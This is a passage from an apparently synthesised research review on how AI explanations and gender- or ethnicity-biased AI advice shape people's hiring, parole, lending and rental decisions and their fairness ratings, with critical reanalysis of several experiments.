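Participants made the last 20 choices right after the AI phase, so even a real shift might have faded within an hour. Kuhl and Bush say future studies should test whether the reversal persists, and they planned follow-ups with more obvious and more subtle biases. No replication seems to have been published as of December 2026.

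The nearest comparison, the rental experiment by Wang and colleagues, had a different result. People there also made decisions alone after using the AI, and their bids no longer differed significantly between Black and White hosts, however biased the AI had been and whether or not it had given explanations. This is a reason not to assume that biased advice has a lasting effect. But the tasks differ too much for it to refute the hiring result, since the rental experiment concerned ethnicity and prices, and the hiring experiment concerned gender and a choice between two people.

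Warning people about the risk of AI error may also be a simpler way to keep them from taking on an AI's bias. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) cites a study in which such a warning reduced how much of the bias people acquired. A warning is easier to write than an explanation, and it doesn't require the employer to know how the tool works.

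Lasting effects would also distort experiments in which the same people decide both with and without AI. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, the parole experiment, some of the 48 participants made their unaided decisions after seeing the AI or the charts of its supposed bias. Varying the order spreads any lasting effect across the conditions but doesn't remove it. The researchers could check for this by looking only at the people who decided alone first.

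### Switching the bias off

Zipperling and colleagues ran experiments on loans and parole, so the results apply to hiring only by analogy. The experiments are useful because they include all four groups of the design described earlier. The researchers mention only two previous studies, from 2019 and 2022, that had varied both how fair an AI was and whether it gave explanations. In both, the effect of explanations on perceived fairness depended on how fair the AI's outcomes were.

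The researchers recruited 280 people in the United States, 140 for each task, and analysed data from 134 in one task and 132 in the other. In the credit task, participants judged whether ten people were eligible for a loan. The biased AI approved three of the five men and one of the five women, while the unbiased AI approved two men and two women. In the parole task, participants predicted whether ten offenders would commit another crime within two years. The biased AI predicted that three of the five men and one of the five women would reoffend, so its bias worked against men.

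For each profile, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's recommendation, and then answered again. Half also saw a global explanation, which showed how much each attribute counted. The credit task used eight attributes, including gender, age, occupation and marital status. Importance scores for this type of model usually show how much an attribute counts but not in which direction, so someone who saw that gender mattered a lot still had to work out whom it helped.

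The recommendations alone were weak evidence of gender bias. If an AI approved four candidates at random from five men and five women, at least three of the four would be men 26% of the time.

The table shows what predicted perceived fairness and overrides. A positive estimate means higher fairness ratings or more overrides, and the p-values come from dividing each estimate by its standard error. The two kinds of match compare a participant's own first answers with the AI's recommendations.

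| | Credit | Parole |
|---|---|---|
| **Perceived fairness** | | |
| Explanation | 0.12 (p = .73) | −0.07 (p = .89) |
| Acceptance-rate match | 3.21 (p = .03) | 10.38 (p < .001) |
| Gender-gap match | 1.29 (p = .40) | 3.44 (p = .04) |
| **Overrides** | | |
| Explanation | 0.68 (p < .001) | 0.02 (p = .83) |
| Acceptance-rate match | −3.58 (p < .001) | −5.34 (p < .001) |
| Gender-gap match | 0.51 (p = .55) | −0.48 (p = .43) |
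| Higher perceived fairness | −0.05 (p = .65) | −0.39 (p = .002) |

Explanations didn't significantly change perceived fairness in either task, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect. In the credit task, explanations could have cut the odds of a higher fairness rating almost in half or more than doubled them. In the parole task, almost 80% of participants called the AI fair, which left little variation to explain.

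In the credit task, explanations roughly doubled the odds of overriding the AI. If people would otherwise have overridden 20% of its recommendations, they would override about 33% with explanations. In the parole task, explanations had no detectable effect, and the data rule out a doubling. The difference between the two tasks is probably not due to chance (p ≈ .001). Perhaps people had stronger opinions about what should count towards a loan, and disliked seeing marital status among the factors listed.

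The credit result doesn't show that explanations exposed the bias, because the published models estimate one effect for both AIs together and don't include whether the AI was biased. Explanations may have increased overrides of the unbiased AI by just as much, in which case they only made people harder to persuade. The experiment's design allows a comparison of how explanations affected overrides of each AI, but the paper doesn't report it.

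### Preferring an AI that agrees

Zipperling and colleagues' main hypothesis was that people would consider an AI fair when its gender bias matched their own. This resembles the selective adherence described earlier, but depends on each person's own decisions rather than a general stereotype. They cite an earlier experiment in which students preferred a biased college-major recommender to one whose bias the researchers had reduced.

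They measured the match in two ways. Let $A_M$ and $A_W$ be the shares of men and women that the AI accepts, and $H_M$ and $H_W$ the shares that the person accepts before seeing its recommendations. In the parole task, "accepting" someone means predicting that they will reoffend. The two measures can then be written as

$$\text{acceptance-rate match} = 1 - \frac{|A_M - H_M| + |A_W - H_W|}{2}$$

$$\text{gender-gap match} = 1 - \frac{|(A_M - A_W) - (H_M - H_W)|}{2}$$

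Both measures run from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. Suppose the AI accepts 60% of men and 20% of women, while a stricter person accepts 40% of men and no women. Their acceptance rates differ by 20 points for each gender, so the acceptance-rate match is 1 − (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.8. But the AI and the person both favour men by 40 points, so the gender-gap match is 1.

Here is how four people would match this AI:

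| Person's own decisions | Men accepted | Women accepted | Acceptance-rate match | Gender-gap match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter, same bias as the AI | 40% | 0% | 0.8 | 1 |
| No gender gap | 40% | 40% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Accepts everyone | 100% | 100% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Opposite bias | 20% | 60% | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The acceptance-rate match is the same for someone who shares the AI's bias exactly and someone who treats men and women equally. It also depends on how lenient people are, so the person who accepts everyone has the lowest match. The gender-gap match is a much better measure of shared bias.

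The acceptance-rate match predicted perceived fairness and overrides in both tasks. The gender-gap match predicted perceived fairness only in the parole task, and it didn't predict overrides in either task. These results suggest that people approve of an AI that accepts about as many men and women as they do. They give less support to Zipperling and colleagues' conclusion that people see an AI as fair when it matches their own gender bias.

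Even this may have little to do with gender. The biased AI's pattern was nearly impossible to see in ten profiles, but every participant could see whether the AI agreed with the answer they had just given. A participant who often answered "eligible" and saw the AI agree might well call it fair at the end without thinking about gender at all.

### Agreement and persuasion

The match is linked to overrides partly because of arithmetic. With five men and five women, a person with an acceptance-rate match of 0.8 must have disagreed with the AI on at least two of the ten profiles, and a person with a match of 0.5 on at least five. People who disagree more often at the start have more chances to override the AI.

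Two reviewers may each give in to the AI in 40% of disagreements, but one may disagree with it on one profile in ten and the other on five. On average, the first would then override 6% of its recommendations and the second 30%, although they are equally easy to persuade. To find out whether people resist an AI that doesn't share their views, researchers should count how often people keep their first answer, using only the cases in which that answer differed from the recommendation.

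The same applies to final outcomes. People whose gender gap matched the AI's at the start also ended up closer to the AI's gap, which would happen even if nobody changed an answer.

The researchers also could only measure the match, not assign it at random, so people who matched the AI may have differed from others in many ways, such as how lenient they were or how carefully they read the profiles. The match could also change after people met the AI, because they saw a recommendation after every profile. From the second profile on, their "own" first answer could already reflect what they had learned from the AI. Someone who found it sensible might start to imitate it, in which case perceived fairness would produce the match rather than result from it. The hiring experiment makes this more plausible, because it suggests that biased advice affects later unaided choices.

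Zipperling and colleagues warn that people may override a fair AI until the final decisions are unfair. That can happen, but their parole task illustrates it poorly. In the profiles shown with the unbiased AI, three of the five men and one of the five women had actually reoffended. The AI predicted that two men and two women would, so it missed a man who reoffended and wrongly flagged a woman who didn't. A participant who corrected both mistakes would have created a 40-point gender gap, making the decisions less fair by the researchers' measure.

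In the parole task, the biased AI came with different profiles, in which two men and two women had reoffended, so any comparison between the two AIs also compares two sets of offenders. Showing everyone the same ten people and changing only the recommendations would have avoided this.

A hiring experiment could test the idea properly by first measuring how much each reviewer favours men or women in, say, 40 choices made without AI. It would then randomly assign reviewers to an AI that favours men, women or neither, with or without reasons for its recommendations. All three AIs should agree with the reviewer's likely choice equally often. For example, an AI that agrees more often on mixed-gender pairs could disagree more often on same-gender pairs. If reviewers who favour men still rate the male-favouring AI as the fairest, they are responding to the shared bias and not just to agreement.

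## Explanations when the bias concerns ethnicity

Few experiments vary both an AI's ethnic bias and its explanations, and no hiring experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so. Wilson and colleagues found that people largely copied racially biased advice, but the AI gave no reasons for it. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) tested three kinds of explanation on 410 HR managers in Germany, but it was about AI literacy, not ethnic bias. Kuhl and Bush used photographs of people of different ethnicities, but their AI was biased only by gender.

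The remaining experiments are a 2022 German hiring experiment in which the AI favoured minority candidates, two experiments on rentals and loans in which the AI penalised minority applicants, and the 2026 parole experiment, in which the AI only appeared to be biased.

### An AI that favoured Turkish-named candidates

Hofeditz, Clausen and colleagues (2022) report the hiring experiment in *Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management* (XAI means explainable AI). In autumn 2021, 194 people in Germany chose candidates on a mock recruitment platform. Two thirds were students, and nearly a third had some experience in human resources.

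Participants chose candidates for three jobs. For each job, they saw six pairs of candidates, with star ratings for qualifications such as work experience and languages. Three of the six pairs mattered for the study. In the IT administration job, one candidate in each of these pairs had a Turkish name. In the project management job, one was older, and in the accounting job, one was a woman. The two candidates in a pair had the same total number of stars.

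Half the participants saw no recommendations. The other half saw an "AI Recommendation" label, which in these pairs always marked the Turkish-named, older or female candidate. The AI was therefore biased in the sense used here, but in favour of people employers often discriminate against.

Half of each group also read an explanation before they started. The explanation was global, so participants saw a text and a diagram of the selection process but never learned why the AI had recommended a particular candidate. According to the text, the developers had emphasised diversity, a panel of experts had chosen the characteristics that the AI considered, and the AI judged candidates by objective criteria. The text also described the AI as intended to encourage more ethical decisions, meaning ones that increase diversity.

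The table converts the published averages into the share of choices that went to each kind of candidate.

| Candidates | Neither | Explanation only | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish-named (IT administration) | 70% | 60% | 66% | 81% |
| Older (project management) | 64% | 63% | 78% | 75% |
| Women (accounting) | 48% | 49% | 59% | 66% |

Without explanations, advice raised the share of older candidates by 14 points (p = .012) and of women by 11 points (p = .03). Only the result for age remains significant after a strict correction for testing three attributes.

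Advice without an explanation was associated with a 4-point drop in the share of Turkish-named candidates. Hofeditz and colleagues present this drop as one of their main findings, but it is far from statistically significant (p = .472), and a rough 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −16 to +7 points. Among people who had read the explanation, advice raised the share from 60% to 81%. Averaged over people with and without explanations, the advice helped these candidates.

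The most reliable result about ethnicity is that the explanation changed how people responded to recommendations (difference in differences of 25 points, p = .002, 95% CI 9 to 41). About 15 of these points come from people who saw recommendations, among whom those who read the explanation chose more Turkish-named candidates. By a rough calculation from the published figures, this part is significant by itself (p ≈ .006). The other 10 points come from people who saw no recommendations, among whom those who read the explanation chose fewer Turkish-named candidates, but this difference could easily be chance (p ≈ .10).

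It seems more likely that the text gave people a reason to accept the AI's preference than that it simply asked them to value diversity. If it had worked by asking them to value diversity, it should also have raised the share of Turkish-named candidates chosen by people without recommendations, and it didn't. Giving people a reason to accept the preference fits the legitimacy prediction, except that the reason was partly true, since the AI did favour diversity.

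Hofeditz and colleagues suggest that people resisted the unexplained recommendations for Turkish-named candidates because they seemed too obviously based on ethnicity, and that the explanation reduced this resistance. However, they didn't measure resistance. They measured trust in AI for hiring only before participants read the explanation or used the platform, so the experiment can't show whether the explanation increased trust.

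The experiment also can't show how much people discriminated on their own. Each candidate seems to have had the same ratings for every participant, and the two candidates in a pair had different ratings for individual skills. Half the comments on the IT job mentioned programming or similar skills, so Turkish-named candidates may have received 70% of the unaided choices because of their skill ratings. The paper presents women's 48% share as a sign of discrimination, but that is almost exactly half.

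### Explaining a bias against minorities

An employer is more likely to worry about an AI that scores minority candidates lower. Wang and colleagues tested this in their rental experiment, using explanations that included the effect of the host's race on the predicted price.

Explanations made people's bids less fair to Black hosts. Without explanations, the median participant bid the same on two very similar listings, one from a Black host and one from a White host. With explanations, the median bid on the Black host's listing was lower by 3.6% of the client's budget, or about $7 out of $200 (p = .032). The effect was smaller but still significant across all ten listings (p = .025).

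Wang and colleagues suggest that explanations led people to see the AI's bias as a hidden pattern in the data. That belief was reasonable, because Black hosts in New York did charge less than White hosts with similar listings ($135 a night compared with $162). Participants earned more by bidding as low as the host would accept, so an AI that deducted money for race could be useful to them. Hiring differs if two candidates are equally qualified, because the reviewer then gains nothing by following the bias.

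The result is an average across the high-bias and low-bias AIs. If it also holds for the low-bias AI, whose explanations barely involved race, the racial deduction shown on screen can't fully explain it.

In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), explanations had the opposite effect. Participants allocated a real $10,000 loan between two borrowers, one of whom the AI had classified as high-risk. They overrode the AI more often when an explanation revealed that it penalised non-White or female borrowers. According to Altiorem's summary of the study, also titled *Preference for explainable AI*, such explanations made people 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards an equal allocation. The summary also gives this as a 40.6% increase, which implies a rise from about 18% to 26%.

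One possible reason for the difference is that Chan's participants could easily act on their objection by funding both borrowers, whereas a travel agent who wanted to treat a Black host better had to offer more of the client's money. A recruiter with one vacancy can't hire both candidates, but a recruiter drawing up a shortlist can often add another candidate.

Many people also avoided the explanations, which limited their effect. In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation.

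### Showing how an AI treats each group

The explanations discussed so far described either the system in general terms or the reasons for one prediction. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, the 2026 parole experiment, tested a display of group-level bias, which shows how the AI's results differ between ethnic groups.

The display compared how often the AI was right when it recommended denying parole to White and Black candidates. Suppose it recommends denial for 50 candidates from each group. If 35 of the White candidates and 25 of the Black candidates would have reoffended, its recommendations are right 70% of the time for the White candidates and 50% for the Black ones, a bias of 20 points. A red line on the chart showed the size and direction of this difference.

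Horizontal bars showed how much each attribute contributed to the gap. The paper proposes calculating each contribution by shuffling that attribute's values among the candidates and measuring the gap again. If shuffling the number of previous crimes reduces the gap from 20 points to 12, that attribute contributes 8 points.

Although these bars look like a feature explanation, a long bar for previous crimes means that the attribute makes the AI less fair overall, not that this candidate's record counted against him. A reviewer who knows about the 20-point gap has good reason to check denials of Black candidates more carefully, but still can't tell which half of them are wrong. A faithful reason for one decision might show whether that decision was wrong, but not whether the same error keeps happening to Black candidates.

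In the experiment, 48 people from the United States, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men, judged profiles based on real criminal records. The researchers had copied each record across ethnicities and sexes, so that no group was more likely to reoffend, and added photographs of faces. Each participant made decisions without AI, with an AI's recommendations, and with both the recommendations and the chart, in varying order.

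The AI was balanced in every respect, including accuracy, so it was right exactly half the time. The charts were random, and half showed high bias and half showed low bias.

The table gives some of the results. Every gap is the average difference between two groups, ignoring its direction.

| | Alone | AI advice | Advice and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
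| Share of denials that were right | 45.3% | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| Black–White gap in denials | 27.1 points | 18.8 points | 14.4 points |
| Black–White gap in wrongful denials | 39.6 points | 19.8 points | 17.0 points |
| Male–female gap in accuracy | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Usability score (0–100) | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

Ten such gaps narrowed from left to right, seven of them significantly after correction. But the paper doesn't test whether the chart narrowed the gaps compared with AI advice alone, which is the comparison an employer would need.

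As with the accuracy gap, the number of decisions explains much of the pattern. If a participant wrongly denied parole 40% of the time regardless of the candidate's ethnicity, chance alone would produce average gaps in wrongful denials of about 36, 27 and 20 points. The balanced advice would shrink the gaps further, because a participant who always followed it would treat all groups identically.

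The results for men and women also suggest that something other than the chart narrowed the ethnic gap. The chart showed only ethnic bias, yet the gap between men and women narrowed about as much as the ethnic gap did. The researchers find this encouraging, but the same thing would happen if both gaps shrank because people made more decisions.

People did significantly better with the chart than with advice alone only on the share of denials that were right (p = .029). But the 45% for people deciding alone is puzzling. Half the candidates would have reoffended, so if people are right in 60% of all their decisions, more than half of all their denials must be right. The figure could be this low if the researchers scored people as zero when they denied nobody in some group, which happens more often with fewer decisions. In that case, some of the improvement is an artefact too.

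The experiment may still contain useful evidence. Each participant saw 16 high-bias charts and 16 low-bias ones, so the researchers could compare decisions made with each kind. They could also report the direction of the gaps, which would show whether people were harsher on Black or White candidates.

The chart also had drawbacks. Participants found the tool significantly less usable with it, and when asked which group the AI was treating unfairly, they were right only 60% of the time. They saw a different chart for each decision, whereas a reviewer using a real tool would see much the same chart every day and might stop looking at it.

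An employer who wants such a display also needs a different measure of bias, because nobody learns how well rejected applicants would have done in the job. The employer could show how often the tool recommends equally qualified candidates from each group.

### Whether ethnicity differs from gender

Explanations moved people closer to the AI in both Goyal and colleagues' loan experiment and the German hiring experiment, but the AIs were biased in different directions. The loan AI was biased against women, and explanations that showed gender reduced the share of women accepted by 13 points. The hiring AI was biased towards Turkish-named candidates, and the explanation raised the share of recommended Turkish-named candidates by 15 points. So these results don't show that explanations harm women and help ethnic minorities.

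The experiments differ in many other ways, including the country, the type of explanation, and whether people chose a candidate, set a price or predicted a crime. Their measures of fairness don't share a scale either, so the number of rejected job applicants can't be directly compared with a $7 lower bid.

Hofeditz and colleagues avoided some of these problems by testing ethnicity and gender with the same participants and the same explanation. Reading the explanation made advice 25 points more effective for Turkish-named candidates and 6 points more effective for women. Because only the first effect was significant, the researchers conclude that explanations work differently depending on the context. But the difference between the two effects isn't clearly significant (p ≈ .08, treating them as independent). Each attribute was also tested with a different job, so any real difference could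 be due to the jobs, IT and accounting, rather than to ethnicity and gender.

A better experiment would use the same jobs and candidates to test gender and ethnic bias, and make the two biases equally strong. Testing whether explanations increase acceptance of ethnic bias more than acceptance of gender bias would take eight groups, because each bias needs the four-group design. If each person made one decision and uptake rates were like those in the earlier invented example, detecting a 4-point difference between the two effects would take about 7,100 people per group, or 57,000 in total, far more than any experiment so far has had.

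Several reasons for a difference are plausible, but there is little evidence for any of them. For example, stereotypes about some ethnic groups may be stronger than those about women, which would make a reason for rejecting a minority candidate seem more believable. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach measured attitudes towards Turkish people, but their algorithm gave no explanations. Stereotypes also depend on the job, so researchers would have to measure what people believe about both groups in the same occupation.

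Another possible reason is visibility, which varies widely even among experiments on ethnicity. Wilson and colleagues indicated ethnicity through names and club memberships, while Wang and colleagues told participants outright that the second of two similar listings had a host of a different race. None of these experiments varied visibility separately to test whether it changed the effect of explanations.

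People may also feel more pressure to appear unprejudiced about ethnicity than about gender. In the German experiment, participants had to give a written reason for every choice, supposedly so that supervisors could keep track. Of the 582 comments on each job, about 8 mentioned ethnicity for the IT job, 27 mentioned gender for the accounting job and 75 mentioned age for the project management job. Nearly all the comments on gender favoured women, and nearly all those on age favoured younger candidates.

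This could mean that people avoided writing about ethnicity, or that they barely considered it. Some clearly felt no pressure to avoid the subject, including one who wrote "I would not invite a Turk".

Chan's experiment provides better evidence that people avoid uncomfortable information. Participants tended to skip explanations when their bonus depended on repayment, especially after learning that the explanations could involve race and gender. This tendency almost disappeared when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones. But the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary treats race and gender together, so it doesn't show which one people preferred not to know about.

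The participants' own group could matter too, as it may have for the nationality preference that Gaudeul and colleagues' fair AI did not remove. Hofeditz and colleagues recorded participants' gender but apparently not their ethnicity, and Wang and colleagues had few Black participants. The parole experiment had equal numbers of Black and White participants, but the paper doesn't compare how they responded to the chart, and with 24 people in each group, only a very large difference would be detectable.

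## How applicants, observers and HR managers rate explained decisions

In most of the experiments so far, people made decisions with advice from an AI, but a rejected applicant has nothing to decide and usually sees one letter about one candidate. Researchers use rating scales to measure what applicants and observers think, and the results depend on what the statements on those scales are about.

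### What the scales measure

Psychologists who study fairness at work distinguish between the outcome, the procedure that led to it, the way the organisation treated people, and the information it gave them. *Rejected by an AI?* (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2025) measured the first three with statements that people rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (fully agree). De Zoeten and Ernst (2025) used a transparency scale with a similar statement about information in *Exploring Trust in Explainable AI Systems*, in an experiment on matching travel companions.

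| What people judge | Sample statement |
|---|---|
| Outcome | "Given the situation, I feel the company made the right personnel selection decision" |
| Procedure | "Whether or not I got the job, I feel the selection process was fair" |
| Treatment | "I was treated with a high degree of respect and sincerity" |
| Information | The system clearly communicates all the criteria behind its recommendation (paraphrased) |

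Suppose a hiring tool that scores women lower sends a woman a polite rejection that lists every criterion. She might rate the treatment and the information highly but the outcome poorly. If she is asked only whether the decision is fair, and her rating rises from 2 to 3 when the employer makes the list clearer, nobody can tell whether she now finds the outcome fairer or just appreciates the list.

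None of the four statements mentions bias, but De Zoeten and Ernst's fairness scale includes a statement that the system "does not favor anyone and does not discriminate". A study of biased recommendations needs a statement like this, preferably with a "can't tell" option, because most applicants can't know whether the system is biased.

People may not distinguish between procedure and outcome even when they rate them on separate scales. Morse, Teodorescu and Bart (2024), in *Perceptions of algorithmic criteria*, found a correlation of .84 between the two ratings. With reliabilities of .72 and .77, the scales would be expected to correlate at only about .74 even if they measured exactly the same thing. Participants had read a job advert but hadn't yet received any outcome, so they probably based both ratings on their general impression.

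### Giving a reason for a rejection

Malin and colleagues surveyed 921 people of working age in Austria. Participants imagined applying for a job as a senior marketing manager, having a rather unpleasant interview with overly personal questions, and receiving a rejection email. An AI chatbot conducted the interview and chose who went through to the next round for half of the participants, and a human recruiter did so for the other half. Half of each group read an explanation that the successful candidates had at least 15 years of relevant experience, as well as experience in senior management and the industry.

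| Average rating (1 to 5) | AI, no reason | AI, reason | Human, no reason | Human, reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 1.86 | 2.18 | 2.18 | 2.23 |
| Procedure | 1.70 | 2.10 | 2.12 | 2.32 |
| Treatment | 1.69 | 2.21 | 2.06 | 2.26 |
| Would recommend the company | 1.49 | 1.86 | 1.75 | 1.94 |

Giving a reason significantly raised all four ratings of the AI's rejection. It also raised ratings of the human's procedure and treatment, but had no significant effect on ratings of the human's decision (p = .360). All the averages stayed below the midpoint of 3, so a reason made the rejection seem less unfair, but not fair.

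The researchers expected reasons to help the human recruiter more than the AI, but reasons helped the AI significantly more on outcome (p = .002) and treatment (p = .009). The difference wasn't significant for procedure or recommending the company. The researchers count these last two results as support for their prediction, although both estimates are in the opposite direction.

The reason was about the successful candidates' experience, yet ratings of how the company had treated the applicant rose the most, even though everyone had read about the same intrusive interview. A reason can apparently improve people's opinion of things it doesn't address, so people can rate a procedure higher without having learned anything about it.

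Nothing in the story suggested that the AI was biased, so the experiment only shows how people react to a respectable reason when they have no cause to suspect discrimination. But a biased tool could send the same letter. Fifteen years of relevant experience can even be a proxy for gender, like unbroken employment in the earlier example.

In the hiring experiment by Lima and colleagues, giving "lack of experience" as the reason raised perceived fairness by a tenth of the scale, but the effect just missed significance. The same reason raised ratings of the AI's procedure by the same proportion in the much larger Austrian sample, so the earlier effect was probably real and the first sample too small to establish it.

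No group received an empty reason, such as "other candidates were more suitable", so the content of the reason may not have mattered.

### The style of the explanation and the candidate's qualifications

Shulner-Tal, Kuflik and colleagues (2024) compared several kinds of explanation in *Who Made That Decision and Why?*. In May 2023, 3,068 people in the United States each read about one job candidate and rated the fairness of one recommendation. The candidate was either above or below average. The recommendation came from either an AI or a human expert, and it was to hire, not to hire, or neutral.

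Some participants saw no explanation. The others saw one of five kinds:

- A case-based explanation described a similar candidate from the system's training data.
- A certification explanation gave the results of an audit of the system.
- A demographic explanation described the people in the training data, for example by age and gender.
- A feature explanation showed how much each of the candidate's attributes had counted.
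- A sensitivity explanation, which is a kind of counterfactual, showed how changes in the attributes would have affected the recommendation.

In a regression, certification and sensitivity explanations for AI recommendations each multiplied the odds of a higher fairness rating by about 1.6 compared with no explanation. In direct comparisons between styles, corrected for the number of comparisons, participants rated these two significantly fairer than demographic explanations, but not significantly fairer than no explanation. Explanation style accounted for less than 2% of the variation in ratings of the AI.

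Demographic explanations may have received low ratings because they told people so little about the candidate. They described the training data and didn't say that the candidate's gender had affected the decision, so the ratings may not reflect people's dislike of explanations that name gender.

Shulner-Tal and colleagues conclude that explanations can narrow or even remove the gap in ratings between AI and human decision-makers. They rely partly on finding no significant difference between ratings of the AI with an explanation and ratings of a human without one (p ≈ .13). As with the null results discussed earlier, this doesn't show that the two are rated equally. The comparison is also between an explained decision and an unexplained one, although human recruiters can give reasons too.

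The candidate's quality and the recommendation affected ratings about as much as the explanation did. The odds of a higher fairness rating for the AI were about 1.4 times as high when it recommended the candidate instead of rejecting them, and about 1.3 times as high when the candidate was above average. Average ratings were high when the recommendation suited the candidate and low when the system rejected a good candidate or recommended a poor one.

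This is a sensible way to judge a single recommendation, but it can't reveal bias between equally qualified people. In the hiring example, a recommendation to hire the man fits his qualifications, so an observer who sees only him has no reason to object.

Applicants also have a personal interest in the result. In *AI-Based Decision Making*, Esch, Fares and colleagues told 329 people that either an AI or a human lecturer had allocated their university course topics. People's opinion of the decision depended on whether they liked their topic, not on who had made the decision. Hiring may be different, since *Applicants’ Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-Driven Hiring Procedures* reports four studies in which people in the role of applicants rated hiring by algorithm as less fair than hiring by humans, whether or not they got the job.

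Researchers disagree about whether explanations help after an unfavourable decision. An earlier study by Shulner-Tal and colleagues found that explanations had a negligible effect on perceived fairness after an unfavourable outcome and a larger one after a favourable outcome. In the Austrian study, every participant received an unfavourable decision, and giving the reason still helped. The 2024 experiment, with 3,068 participants, could have compared favourable and unfavourable outcomes, but the paper leaves this for future research.

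### HR managers who felt better informed

HR managers see more than applicants do, but they may not understand what they see. In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, the 2025 experiment, 410 HR managers in Germany looked at a recreation of a commercial dashboard that ranked applicants. The ranking was puzzling because the top applicant had a grade of A but a much lower skill match than those below.

Everyone rated the dashboard first without an explanation, then with one of three explanations: a list of important features, a counterfactual, or the general criteria for the ranking. The rating combined trustworthiness, transparency, comprehensibility, usefulness, and whether managers felt able to act on the information. For each version, they also judged five factual statements, such as "The person in second place has more suitable skills", as "yes", "no" or "you can't tell".

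The table shows the averages before and after the explanation, with correct answers broken down by how much the managers said they knew about AI. An asterisk marks a significant change in correct answers, before correcting for the number of tests.

| Explanation | Perceived quality (1 to 5) | Correct answers, low knowledge | Correct answers, medium | Correct answers, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 3.10 → 3.31 | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
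| Counterfactual | 2.81 → 3.10 | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.85 → 3.11 | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

All three explanations significantly improved the managers' opinion of the dashboard, but only one group understood it significantly better. Even that gain may be exaggerated, because this group started with an unusually low score. Random guessing would get 1.67 of the five statements right on average, so a score of 2.04 is not much better.

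The evidence that explanations made understanding *worse* is weaker. After a strict correction for nine comparisons, only one of the four declines remains significant, the one on ranking criteria among managers with medium knowledge. All the managers also saw the explained version second, and no group saw the plain dashboard twice, so some may have done worse because they were tired. The extra information may also have changed some correct answers from "you can't tell" to "yes" or "no", which would make the scores hard to compare.

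The managers didn't rate fairness, and the researchers didn't tell them that the tool was biased. But the experiment shows that managers' feeling of being well informed is poor evidence that an explanation would help them catch a bias. A future version could add a statement such as "A man with the same qualifications would have had the same rank", for which the correct answer on most dashboards would be "you can't tell".

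### Telling applicants that the AI is fair

An employer can also make a general promise about its tool. Morse and colleagues tested three such promises on US workers and analysed responses from 557 of them. Participants imagined finding a suitable job advert with a notice that algorithms helped to screen applications. Every participant read that the algorithms were designed to be fair with respect to race, gender, age and other protected characteristics.

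One group also read in the notice that the algorithms were blind to these characteristics. A second group read that the algorithms ensured similar selection rates for Black and White applicants, and a third that they ensured similar rates for *qualified* Black and White applicants. The control group read the notice without any of these additions.

The promise of blindness raised ratings of procedure from 3.35 to 3.57 on a five-point scale (p ≈ .01 in a direct comparison of the published averages). Ratings of the outcome and of overall fairness rose by about as much. These increases just miss significance in a direct comparison but are significant in the paper's regressions, which adjust for people's views on AI and other characteristics.

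However, because of how the researchers coded the groups, these regressions compare each notice with the average of all four groups, although the paper describes them as comparisons with the control group. This matters most for the promise of similar rates for qualified applicants. The paper reports that this promise made the algorithms seem less fair overall than the control notice did, but the plain averages were 3.45 with the promise and 3.43 without it.

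The experiment is also a weak test of promises to monitor outcomes, because people who read them were not significantly more likely than the control group to think that the algorithms ensured equal outcomes or equal opportunities. The control group had already read that the algorithms were fair, so many of them may have assumed this anyway.

The promise of blindness had a significant effect among women and non-binary people but not among men. The paper doesn't test whether the two effects differ, and a rough calculation gives p ≈ .09 for the difference, so men may well respond too. Interest in applying hardly changed (2.97 against 2.86 in the control group). Yakov Bart, one of the researchers, nevertheless recommends in Northeastern University's *Job applicants perceive AI-powered hiring process as more fair* that companies consider this approach to attract applicants.

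Research on proxies shows that a tool that ignores gender can still discriminate, as Morse and colleagues acknowledge. An employer could therefore make a biased tool seem fairer by truthfully promising that it ignores gender.

University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* (2025) describes an experiment by Cameron Piercy and Rebecca Baumler in which a promise of unbiased decisions also backfired. Nearly 250 people completed an online job application and received an acceptance or a rejection from an algorithm, a hiring manager, or a manager using an algorithm. Some participants also read that the decision-maker had made 1,000 hiring decisions and was known to be unbiased.

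This assurance made decisions seem fairer when a manager made them, with or without an algorithm, but less fair when an algorithm made them alone. A job-related justification, such as the applicant's lack of a qualification that others had, did help. The university gives no figures, so the size of these effects is unclear.

The Kansas and Northeastern studies tested different promises, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. People can picture the procedure described by "the algorithm doesn't consider gender", but they have to take the employer's word for the result when told "the algorithm is unbiased". The Kansas participants had also just received a decision about themselves, while those in the Northeastern study had only read an advert.

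Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair*, suggest another reason such assurances may fail. They argue that people can see an algorithm as unfair even when it removes human bias, because they think it reduces them to numbers and overlooks their circumstances.

People also don't seem to suspect bias just because they see a person's gender. In de Zoeten and Ernst's experiment, 188 participants, mostly students, looked at the profiles of two women or two men who wanted to travel together. Each participant said whether the two should form a travel group, and an AI then always disagreed. Participants rated the AI's fairness at 4.50 out of 7 when the travellers were women and 4.53 when they were men (p = .835).

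Although the sample was small, a difference of more than about 0.4 points is unlikely. The participants had no bias to notice, because both travellers were always the same gender and nothing suggested that the AI treated women differently from men. De Zoeten and Ernst nevertheless worry that the participants were unaware of the risks of AI for women.

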